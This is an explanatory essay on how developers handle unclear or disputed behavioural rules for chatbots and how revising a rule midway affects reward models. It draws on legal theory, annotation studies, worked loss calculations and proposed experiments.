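A golden set can only test a new wording if the rule's owner knows what the verdicts should be. Sometimes the owner doesn't know, because nobody considered the case when writing the rule, or because the people responsible for it still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes the owner knows the verdict, but explaining it would make the document too long for raters to keep in mind. In either case, rewriting may do more harm than good, and a developer has other ways to handle the disagreement.

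### Reasons to leave a rule open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park, for example, clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought drafters could not settle all such questions in advance, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had not weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars. If they define "vehicle" as anything with a motor, they ban toy cars and electric wheelchairs without having considered either.

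Sparrow's rule "Do not offer financial advice" was written for a chatbot that could only talk. If a later model can move a user's money between accounts, someone has to decide whether moving it into an index fund counts as advice. If the rule had carefully defined "advice" as a kind of statement, the transfer would not have counted, even though nobody had considered that case when writing the definition.

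Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. In this sense, a behavioral rule like "minimize harm" is a standard. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write because the drafter has to decide the answer beforehand, while a standard takes more work to apply because people have to decide it in each case. Precise rules are therefore worth writing for situations that come up often.

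Companies apply behavioral rules to a huge number of conversations, so wording them precisely for common requests is usually worth the effort. But a sentence about a rare case also takes some of the raters' attention when they judge every other case. Three of Berlin and Swanda's four annotators did not flag requests for pirated films, although their long document listed piracy as a crime. Liao and colleagues' model judges were inconsistent far more often with 57 rules than with two.

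Clear wording also can't settle a disagreement about values. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. The project started from a list of 21 principles. One is that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the next is that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both are easy to understand, and more precise wording would only make the contradiction more obvious.

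Vague wording can help people with different values agree on a text. He et al. note that legislators may support an ambiguous statute because each expects their own reading to prevail. A company's safety and product teams might adopt a vague rule on financial advice for the same reason, but that would leave their disagreement to the raters.

### The power that open wording gives to raters

An open rule leaves unclear cases to whoever applies it, and US courts strike down some vague laws partly because they give enforcers too much discretion. In 1971 the Supreme Court rejected a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies on the sidewalk, which in practice let the police decide which gatherings were crimes. He et al. suggest that developers could adopt a similar doctrine against excessively vague principles. They accept that broad standards can adapt to new circumstances, but argue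 that this flexibility is safer in a legal system, where judges explain their decisions and higher courts review them. Raters usually give no reasons for their decisions, and there is no appeal process.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much power annotators have and how they use it. They studied pairs of responses from which an annotator had picked the better one, not violation labels. For every pair, they determined which response each principle favored, if either, and then sorted the pairs into three groups:

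- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other. In an emergency, for example, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- **Conflict:** two principles favor different responses. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

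When the principles agree on which of two responses is better, annotators have no legitimate discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to choose the other one. They measure an annotator's arbitrariness as the share of such pairs on which the annotator chooses the response the principles disfavor, excluding pairs where the annotator has no preference. An annotator who chose at random would score 50%.

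For conflicts, they calculate how often an annotator sides with one principle over another. They convert these rates into a priority weight w for each principle, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses. The model is

P(annotator sides with c over d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_d)).

If an annotator sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in three conflicts out of four, the annotator's weights for those two principles should differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Buyl and colleagues define the discretion discrepancy between two annotators as the share of principle pairs that the two rank in opposite orders. This share is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

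Buyl and colleagues applied the 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o decided which response in each pair, if either, each principle favored. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and every principle favored neither response in more than half of them.

| Who chose the better response | Arbitrary choices, HH-RLHF | Arbitrary choices, PKU | Discrepancy from people, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy from people, PKU |
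|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, after reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The 28.9% figure shows that the labels often depart from what GPT-4o would infer from the principles, but it doesn't show that the annotators were careless or abused their power. They had never seen these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The measure also treats GPT-4o's reading of every principle as correct, which is why GPT-4o itself looks almost perfect. And one principle is enough for a consensus, so if "be helpful" favors a response and the other 20 principles favor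 neither response, an annotator who rejects that response as harmful counts as arbitrary.

The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's discrepancy from people on HH-RLHF was 69.0% before reinforcement learning and 71.2% after. The test may be part of the problem, since it asked the language model to name the better of two responses. A score of 67% for arbitrary choices is worse than random, so this small model may have been bad at the task.

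Buyl and colleagues also explain why rewriting may only replace one problem with another. More specific principles conflict less often, but they apply to fewer cases and so leave more indifference. Adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates new conflicts.

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can remove the need for judgement. Even a clearly stated principle may leave open which facts of a case matter and how to weigh it against other principles. Razeghi therefore wants developers to make these judgements traceable and open to criticism, for example by recording why one principle overrode another, much as a judge writes an opinion.

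This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one against rewriting, because a developer can reduce the number of cases that depend on judgement, even though some always will. For example, the rule "Do not name a specific investment product" needs some judgement, but most raters would apply it the same way to most responses.

Razeghi also warns that fixed pairs of responses show only part of how a model applies its principles. When a request is unclear, a model might ask a question, refuse or answer tentatively. A developer has to look at the model's own responses to find out which it does.

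### Telling judges how to read

A developer can leave a rule's wording alone and tell every judge to interpret it the same way, as He and colleagues did with five models. The table shows the average entropy of the models' verdicts without such an instruction and under three of the 12 reading strategies: serving the rule's purpose ("broad"), treating a list as complete ("negative implication") and not stretching a rule to matters it doesn't address ("omitted case").

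| What the response must do | No instruction | Broad | Negative implication | Omitted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

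Entropy was highest or nearly highest on every rule when raters judged without an instruction, so some instruction was usually better than none. But the broad reading lowered entropy by about a third for the rule on assumptions and raised it slightly for the rule on human control.

A drop in average entropy can also hide new disagreement on conversations where the models used to agree. For each strategy, He and colleagues took the average drop in entropy on conversations that had divided the models and subtracted the average rise on those where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, this net effect was positive under only one strategy, even though all 12 lowered the overall average. This is probably because the models had originally disagreed on about 86% of conversations, so a small improvement on those can outweigh a large deterioration on the other 14%. A developer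 who adopts a reading instruction should therefore recheck the cases where the models had agreed.

An instruction also settles verdicts that the owner may never have considered. Under Sparrow's rule, for example, negative implication gives a verdict against general remarks on mortgages. If the drafters forgot about borrowing, the judges will now agree on the wrong verdict. The owner would have discovered this mistake sooner by writing a sentence about mortgages.

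### Deciding by precedent

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States also rely on earlier decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, adapted this approach for human and model judges. Their process has three steps:

1. Software retrieves past cases whose text is similar to the new one.
2. The judge marks each past case as a precedent or as not applicable because it differs in some important way.
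3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new verdict.

A judge who works from precedents has to decide which old cases resemble the new one, but doesn't have to interpret an abstract rule. Other people can see which precedents the judge used, so two judges who disagree can find out where they diverged.

Chen and Zhang tested the process with 35 people from three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated how toxic posts were. Other participants used written guidelines to decide. For four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents were significantly more accurate than those based on guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and 20.8 to 32.9 points when a language model did.

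These improvements were significant only when the precedents were binding. People who reviewed the same precedents and then decided for themselves did not do significantly better than people with guidelines. A developer who only shows raters past cases may therefore gain much less.

Online communities often have unwritten norms, which gives precedents an advantage over guidelines that they might not have over a detailed behavioral rule. Precedents also need reliable past decisions, since a mistake can spread to every similar case. Similar texts can also require different verdicts. Under the revised financial-advice rule, for example, the verdict on the remark about people in their thirties depends on whether the user has given an age. A search based on similar wording would retrieve cases of both kinds, and the judge would have to notice which difference matters. A short explanation with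 each precedent would help, though it would start to look like a rule.

### Dropping criteria that judges can't apply

A developer with many criteria can also discard the ones that cause disagreement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score based on how often all the judges agree about it:

(1 + responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + all responses judged).

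Under the strictest setting, a criterion is kept if it scores at least 0.80. With ten responses, that requires agreement on at least nine, which gives 10/12, or 0.83. Agreement on eight gives 0.75, so the criterion is dropped.

This is less strict than requiring judges to agree unanimously on every response. An earlier method required unanimity with three judges and ten systems, and kept only about 26% of its criteria. Chen and colleagues calculate that even if every criterion were clear, judges who each made random errors 4.5% of the time would produce the same result.

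On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The editing procedure that Han and Kim tested had no such success with people. However, the second kappa covers only the criteria that the filter kept, and removing the criteria that judges find hardest should raise overall agreement even if the judges get no better at the rest. On the same tasks, a criterion's score had a correlation of only 0.127 with its agreement with human labels, so the filter was a poor guide to which criteria the judges got right.

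But filtering removes much of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues' filter kept 286 of 624 criteria for financial recommendations and 81 of 195 for financial evidence. That may be acceptable for a test of report quality, where several criteria measure much the same thing, but a developer can't discard a rule against threats just because judges find it difficult to apply.

The filter uses raw agreement, so it may keep an unclear rule that rarely applies. It needs at least three judges, because with two it measures only their pairwise agreement.

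### Leaving disputed responses out of training

Developers can keep all the rules and ignore the responses on which judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges* while training a small Qwen model to answer medical questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored them against a list of criteria. If the judges' ratings of a response differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced its score with the average score of the undisputed responses to that question. The training method, GRPO, compares each response's score with the average for its question, so the disputed response had no effect on training.

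This masking affected about 5% of responses and raised the trained model's score on HealthBench from 0.307 to 0.347. The best model trained with a single judge scored 0.339. The 95% intervals overlap (0.337 to 0.357 with masking and 0.329 to 0.349 with the single judge), so masking may not be better than using a single judge.

The results for other thresholds, on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, make the improvement look even less certain:

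| Largest allowed gap, as a share of the scale | Responses masked | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Masking 2% of responses lowered the score by four points, but masking 5% raised it. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than the masking itself, and the intervals don't include them because they reflect only the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues also used this sample to choose the threshold of 0.30, which makes that setting look somewhat better than it is. With another pair of judges, masking combined with ordinary ratings scored only 0.295, lower than either judge alone.

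Masking would also remove far more data if the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts. Two such judges either agree or disagree completely, so any threshold would exclude every response they disagree on. In Zhang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's Model Spec, masking would have excluded nearly a third of the responses that Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 judged.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious risk, which is that masking discards the warning when one judge correctly notices a dangerous response and the other misses it. Suppose a user describes chest pain and the model recommends rest. A judge who overlooks the symptom might give the response a high score, and the model would then avoid a penalty because the judges disagreed. It would be safer to send a disputed response to a person whenever either judge reports a serious violation, and to mask only the remaining disputed responses.

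### Training on the spread of verdicts

A developer can train a reward model to predict rater splits instead of discarding them. If three of five raters call a response a violation, the developer could label it 0.6 instead of the usual majority label of 1, and the reward model's estimate for such responses would settle at 0.6. Training on the five votes separately has the same effect. The reward model learns to distinguish a 3–2 split from a unanimous verdict, which it can't learn from majority labels because they are the same in both cases.

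The developer can then decide how to handle an estimate near 0.5. It might reduce the penalty or send the response to a human reviewer. But it can't tell from the estimate why the raters split. The estimate also depends on who the raters are, so a developer that hires a different group could end up with a different reward model without changing its rule.

Liu and colleagues used another kind of spread, the uncertainty within each judge. For two of their judges, they read the probability assigned to every rating from 1 to 5. From these they calculated an average rating E and a variance, and gave each judge the weight

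c = 1 / (1 + variance).

If one judge is certain of a 4, then E is 4 and c is 1. If the other is evenly split between 1 and 5, then E is 3, the variance is 4 and c is 0.2. The weighted average is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or 3.83, compared with 3.5 if both judges count equally.

Weighting alone gave a HealthBench score of 0.330, below the 0.338 and 0.339 from using each judge alone. Weighting and masking together gave 0.364, the best result in the study. This combination also scored highest on a set of difficult science questions, but its lead over the best single judge (0.412 to 0.406) was not statistically significant. A judge's uncertainty therefore seems to contain useful information, but this method discarded the largest disagreements between judges.

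### Matching the repair to the problem

Rewriting is most clearly the right repair when a rule is ambiguous. If "advice" has two readings, the rule's owner can pick one and write it down. Precedents would teach raters the chosen reading more slowly, and training on the spread of ratings would preserve the confusion, since a penalty of 0.5 is wrong under both readings. A reading instruction makes sense mainly when the developer can't edit the text, perhaps because it comes from a regulator. Masking can keep unsettled labels out of training for the few days the owner needs to decide.

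When a rule is vague, a penalty of 0.5 may be right for a borderline case. A recommendation that considers some of a user's circumstances is partly personal advice, and a reward model that learned this would not need an arbitrary line. A written cutoff is better if borderline cases are common and the company must treat users alike, or if it must explain its verdicts to them. Where any simple cutoff would give silly results, precedents can show roughly where the line falls.

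Whether to write new text for a gap depends on how often the case comes up. Users will predictably ask a chatbot that discusses money about mortgages, so the owner should add a sentence about borrowing. Hart's argument applies to cases nobody expected, such as a model moving a user's savings. The owner should decide the first few of these individually and record the reasons. After several similar decisions, the owner will know enough to write a rule. Masking is a poor choice here because it would leave the model without guidance where guidance matters most.

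If one rule should always win a conflict, the rules need a written order of priority. For example, a rule protecting children should always win over a user's instructions. Other conflicts depend on details that binding precedents can capture and a fixed ranking can't. A blunt "Index fund" may be a reasonable answer for someone investing £50 but a bad one for someone investing a pension. The owner could also use Buyl and colleagues' priority weights to see which rule raters currently favor, although that doesn't establish which rule should win.

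When raters disagree because of their values, the developer must first decide whether everyone needs the same behavior. If so, the rule's owner should openly choose a position and write it into the rule, and raters should apply it even if they disagree with it. If not, the developer can ask raters for their own views and train on the distribution of those views, or keep separate precedents for different communities. Dropping the disputed criterion or masking the disputed responses would be the worst option, because if most raters share one outlook, the responses removed from training will often be those that only a minority objected to.

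## What does changing a rule midway do to a reward model?

By the time a developer rewrites a rule, raters may already have labelled thousands of responses under the old wording. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on content moderation, notes that relabelling old data after a guideline changes is often impractical. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, also mention the cost of relabelling when a company wants to change a model's safety behavior. Developers therefore have a reason to train the reward model on the old and new labels together.

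Whether changing a rule midway makes the reward model inconsistent depends on which kind of consistency the developer wants. The model could match the current rule, apply the same standard to early and late batches, or give similar responses similar scores even when they differ in length or tone. Matching the current rule matters most, because a reward model trained only on the old labels might be consistent in the other two ways but would still enforce a rule the developer has abandoned.

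### How a reward model averages two rules

Take one class of responses, such as general recommendations about investing to users who have said nothing about themselves. Suppose a share q of the labels on this class came from the old wording, under which raters called a fraction a of the responses violations. The rest came from the new wording, with a violation rate of b. If the input to the reward model doesn't include the rule version, and nothing else distinguishes the batches, the model can only learn one estimate p for the whole class. Its average training loss is

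q[−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p)] + (1 − q)[−b log p − (1 − b) log(1 − p)].

Collecting terms gives −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), where

m = qa + (1 − q)b.

This is the loss for a single set of labels with violation rate m, so it is lowest at p = m. A reward model that predicts ratings by minimizing squared error averages the two versions in the same way, with a and b as the mean ratings.

Suppose the owner of Sparrow's rule on financial advice clarifies that general recommendations are allowed. Under the old wording, raters split evenly on them, so a = 0.5. Under the new wording, they call only 5% violations, mostly by mistake. If the developer has 6,000 old labels and 4,000 new ones, q is 0.6 and

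m = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

Without the revision, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5, so the new labels helped. But 0.32 is still far from 0.05, and the chatbot in training would receive about a third of the full penalty for something the rule now allows.

The estimate's distance from the new rule is m − b = q(a − b). Where both wordings give the same verdicts, a equals b and the old labels don't shift the estimate. Where the wordings differ, adding new labels reduces the error slowly. The developer would need 48,000 new labels alongside the 6,000 old ones to bring the estimate down to 0.10. The original 4,000 new labels alone would have given 0.05.

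A reversal does more damage. Suppose the old rule forbade bare choices such as "Index fund", and raters called 90% of them violations. The company then decides to allow them, and the rate falls to 10%. With equal numbers of old and new labels,

m = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Two raters judging independently would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) if both used the same wording, old or new, but only 18% of the time if one used the old wording and the other used the new. Each dataset is fairly consistent, but a reward model trained on both learns the same estimate as it would from coin tosses.

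A developer who measured agreement separately in each batch would see nothing wrong. Masking disputed responses would not help much, because the raters of each response mostly agreed. Someone who later noticed the estimate of 0.5 might conclude that the new wording was unclear and revise it again.

Many reward models learn from comparisons between two responses instead of violation labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The first response's score minus the second's represents the log odds that a rater will prefer the first.

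Averaging old and new labels doesn't move these scores in proportion to the share of new labels. Suppose raters preferred a general recommendation to a refusal 50% of the time under the old rule and 95% of the time under the new one. The correct difference between the two responses' scores is 0 under the old rule and ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, under the new one. If 60% of the labels are old and 40% are new, raters prefer the recommendation 68% of the time overall, which gives a difference of 0.75, only 26% of the way from the old value to the new one.

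These calculations treat each class of responses separately. A real reward model generalizes from one response to others like it, so changing the labels on investment advice might also shift its scores for remarks about mortgages, even if nobody relabelled those.

### When the responses change along with the rule

The averages also hold only if a response contains no clues about when raters labelled it. Responses often do contain such clues, because developers keep training the chatbot while they collect labels, so later responses tend to come from a newer model. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on responses from their latest model, although most came from earlier models trained on human demonstrations.

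Newer responses can look very different from older ones. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. The responses in it average 1,493 characters, three times the 497 in the company's earlier HelpSteer dataset.

Suppose 80% of the older chatbot's general recommendations in the financial-advice example are short and 80% of the newer chatbot's are long. The violation rates are still 0.5 under the old wording and 0.05 under the new, regardless of length.

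| Response | Old labels | New labels | Share labelled violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,800 | 800 | 0.44 |
| Long | 1,200 | 3,200 | 0.17 |
| All | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.32 |

The reward model can now lower its loss by using length as a clue. It would penalize short recommendations about two and a half times as heavily as long ones, although the current rule treats them alike. Reinforcement learning could then teach the chatbot to give the same advice in more words.

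Testing the reward model on a random sample of withheld labels would not expose this, because most of the short responses in the sample would also have old labels. A reward model that used length would do better on that test than one that ignored it.

The same problem affects comparisons of rater agreement before and after an edit. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random set, discussed them and refined the guidelines. They then applied the refined guidelines to three other sets, and disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated, 120 "near-moderated" posts and no safe posts. We can't tell from these numbers whether the edit helped, because the kind of post also changed.

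### Testing a new reward model on old labels

Developers also need to check which version of the rule their test labels came from. Suppose bare choices make up 10% of a test set, and the company has reversed its rule on them. One reward model follows the old rule and marks them all as violations, while another follows the new rule and passes them all. Each judges 95% of the other responses correctly. As before, raters mislabel 10% of bare choices under either wording.

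| Wording behind the test labels | Accuracy of the old-rule model | Accuracy of the new-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| Half old, half new | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| New | 86.5% | 94.5% |

The developer would reject the better model if they used the old test set, because that model had learned the rule change. If they used a random sample from both periods, they couldn't tell the two models apart.

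Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that order reflected what they really cared about. The evaluation order is a sensible standard for judging the finished chatbot, but changing priorities after training makes failures harder to diagnose. A harmful response could mean that the reward model learned its labels badly, or that it correctly learned to put helpfulness first.

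### Projects that changed their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues also changed InstructGPT's instructions during labeling, both to fix confusing or inconsistent parts and because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. At first, labelers judged whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class. Because the questions changed, not every prompt has an answer to every question.

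This is good evidence that instructions change in real projects, but the researchers did not compare reward models from before and after a change. They did run a similar test on differences between people, splitting the labelers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time, and testing them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. A developer could split labels by rule version in the same way. If a reward model trained on old labels did much worse on new ones, that would suggest that the edit, or something else that changed with it, had altered the verdicts.

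Wang and colleagues report agreement before and after they clarified their guidelines. Annotators rated responses on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. During collection, the researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, settled edge cases such as whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights large differences between ratings more heavily than small ones.

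| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After the improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Agreement rose on every quality, but the clarifications were only one of the improvements. If the first three annotators differed widely on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the contractor removed annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. The final filtering removed about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still too far apart. In total, the team excluded about half of all annotations.

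Some of these steps raise agreement even if nobody understands the guidelines any better. With yes-or-no labels, at least three of any five votes match, so keeping the three closest would produce perfect agreement even from coin tosses. The effect in HelpSteer2 must have been smaller, because ratings had five levels and most responses never went to extra annotators (the average of 3.41 annotators per response suggests that about a fifth did). Still, nobody can say how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from clearer guidelines.

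On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while one trained from the same base model on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%. But the two datasets had different prompts and responses, and HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, so the comparison supports the collection process as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the clarifications. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that reward models improve with verified data and clear annotation protocols, but it didn't test changing the protocol midway.

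*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a better-controlled experiment. Crowd workers read a short text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Data collection ran for five one-week rounds. A baseline group of 37 workers kept the same task throughout. For another 30 workers, linguists studied the data after each round and updated the instructions. A third group of 32 received the updates and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

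The updates targeted shortcuts a model could exploit. For example, if a word appeared mostly in incorrect statements, a model could guess the label without reading the text, so the linguists banned workers from using that word in such statements. They also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a statement that shared no content words with the text.

After each round, the researchers trained a language model on all the data a group had produced so far. In the groups with updates, models gained less from the shortcut of reading only the statement, and the validated test examples were harder, with accuracy about five points lower than in the baseline group. Training on this data did not detectably improve performance on tests from other sources. Annotators also agreed somewhat less, with a kappa of 0.64 with updates and 0.63 with updates and chat, compared with 0.71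 for the baseline. The researchers suggest that this was because harder examples were more difficult to validate.

The parallel baseline group makes this experiment more informative than a before-and-after comparison, because any trend that affected everyone would have appeared in that group too. But the groups with updates also received bonuses and more feedback, so the wording of the instructions was not the only difference between them and the baseline group.

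Parrish and colleagues changed what workers wrote without changing what the labels meant. "Definitely correct" meant the same thing in the first week as in the fifth, so the model did not have to average two standards. The experiment shows that a developer can update instructions midway and train on the accumulated data without obvious harm when the labels keep their meaning. It provides little evidence about a rule change that turns violations into permitted responses.

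### Standards that move while the text stays the same

The standard that raters apply can change even when a rule's wording stays the same. Some labelling methods, including the one Ruggeri and colleagues tested, assume that the guidelines stay the same throughout annotation. But the people who own a rule may change their minds about it as they read responses, and raters may become stricter or more lenient without noticing.

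In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed owners changing their minds about their criteria. Nine people who build products with language models graded a model's attempts to extract the names of things mentioned in tweets, and used software to turn their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide what their criteria were. The paper calls this criteria drift.

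Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

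Such changes could be improvements or just excuses for the model's habits. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern and raises the question of how much people are refining their criteria and how much they are reacting to the particular outputs they see. Settling for mostly proper nouns might be a more realistic standard, or the participants might have become used to a common mistake. Shankar and colleagues also warn that replacing the model can cause further drift, because people will see different outputs. With only nine participants and one short task, the study can't show how often this happens in long labelling projects.

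Raters' standards can also depend on how common violations are. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers told people to be consistent, and even when they paid people for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

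The researchers found the same pattern in a task closer to rule enforcement. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If chatbot raters behave this way, they may start marking milder responses as violations when the chatbot improves. For example, if an older model often told users which shares to buy and a newer one doesn't, raters may judge a general remark about index funds more harshly than before, even though the rule hasn't changed.

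The shift can also go the other way. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the task with dots and reduced the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms. Participants who did the task with feedback first seemed to keep their stricter standard for "blue" when they later did it without feedback.

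As violations become rare, raters might therefore flag too many responses without feedback from a golden set, and too few with it. These effects may be weaker for a detailed behavioral rule than for the word "blue", which the participants had to define for themselves. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* also found that people widened the concept when cases became rarer, but the effects were small. A model judge that receives each response in a separate prompt can't compare it with earlier ones, but the standard could still change if the developer switched to a newer model.

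Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured such a shift in the labels and then in trained models. On a medical labelling platform, 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells, called blasts, in images. A third of the images came with feedback. The researchers always included blasts in 20% of the images without feedback, but in either 20% or 50% of those with feedback.

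The task and its definition were the same for everyone, but people who saw fewer blasts in the feedback images missed more of them in other images. When the researchers took the majority of nine people's yes-or-no answers, the group with 20% blasts in its feedback missed 28% of the blasts. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%, so they picked up most of the raters' bias. With balanced feedback, both the labels and the classifiers had fewer misses but more false alarms.

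This matters for rule changes because the owner will often revise the golden set at the same time as the rule. If the new set contains a larger share of violations, raters may become stricter for that reason alone. The developer would then attribute the change to the new wording when it came partly from the feedback. But Epping and colleagues trained each classifier on labels from a single condition, so they did not test what happens when a model learns from labels from several conditions.

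### The missing experiment

A literature search found no controlled experiment on how changing a rule partway through labelling affects a reward model, though one may exist. The closest work tests other kinds of imperfect labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares two types of reward model at simulated labelling error rates of 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry models, which turn score differences into preference probabilities as InstructGPT's reward model did, performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The performance of models that treated the task as ordinary classification declined less as the error rate rose.

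In that simulation, mistakes were most likely when two responses were close in quality, but the correct label was always more likely than the wrong one. In the example of bare choices, by contrast, 90% of the old labels are wrong after the reversal, and they all concern the same kind of response. A type of reward model that performs well with scattered errors may perform poorly with these.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models trained on the same response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. One was trained on the original human labels, and the other on new labels based on the five safety rules most relevant to each pair. A test of changing a rule midway would also need a model trained on a mix of the two sets of labels.

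Such an experiment could start with responses from an older and a newer chatbot. The researchers would randomly assign raters to the old or new wording and have both groups work during the same weeks, with the same mix of responses and the same kind of feedback. Every response would receive labels under both wordings. The researchers could then assemble different training sets from the same material:

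| Labels used for training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Old labels on all responses | Shows what happens without a revision |
| New labels on all responses | Shows the best result the new wording can give |
| Old and new labels assigned at random | Measures the effect of averaging two rules |
| Old labels on the older chatbot's responses, new labels on the newer one's | Adds the effect of changing the chatbot at the same time |
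| New labels on the newer chatbot's responses only | Shows whether discarding old labels would be better |

The rule's owner would label a separate test set under the new wording. It should include both cases the revision changed and cases it left alone, because training on old labels may raise scores on the unchanged cases while lowering them on the changed ones. Pairs of test responses that give the same advice at different lengths would show whether the reward model had tied the rule change to style. Each training set would need several training runs, since results can vary by several points for no obvious reason, as they seem to have done in Liu and colleagues' tests of masking.

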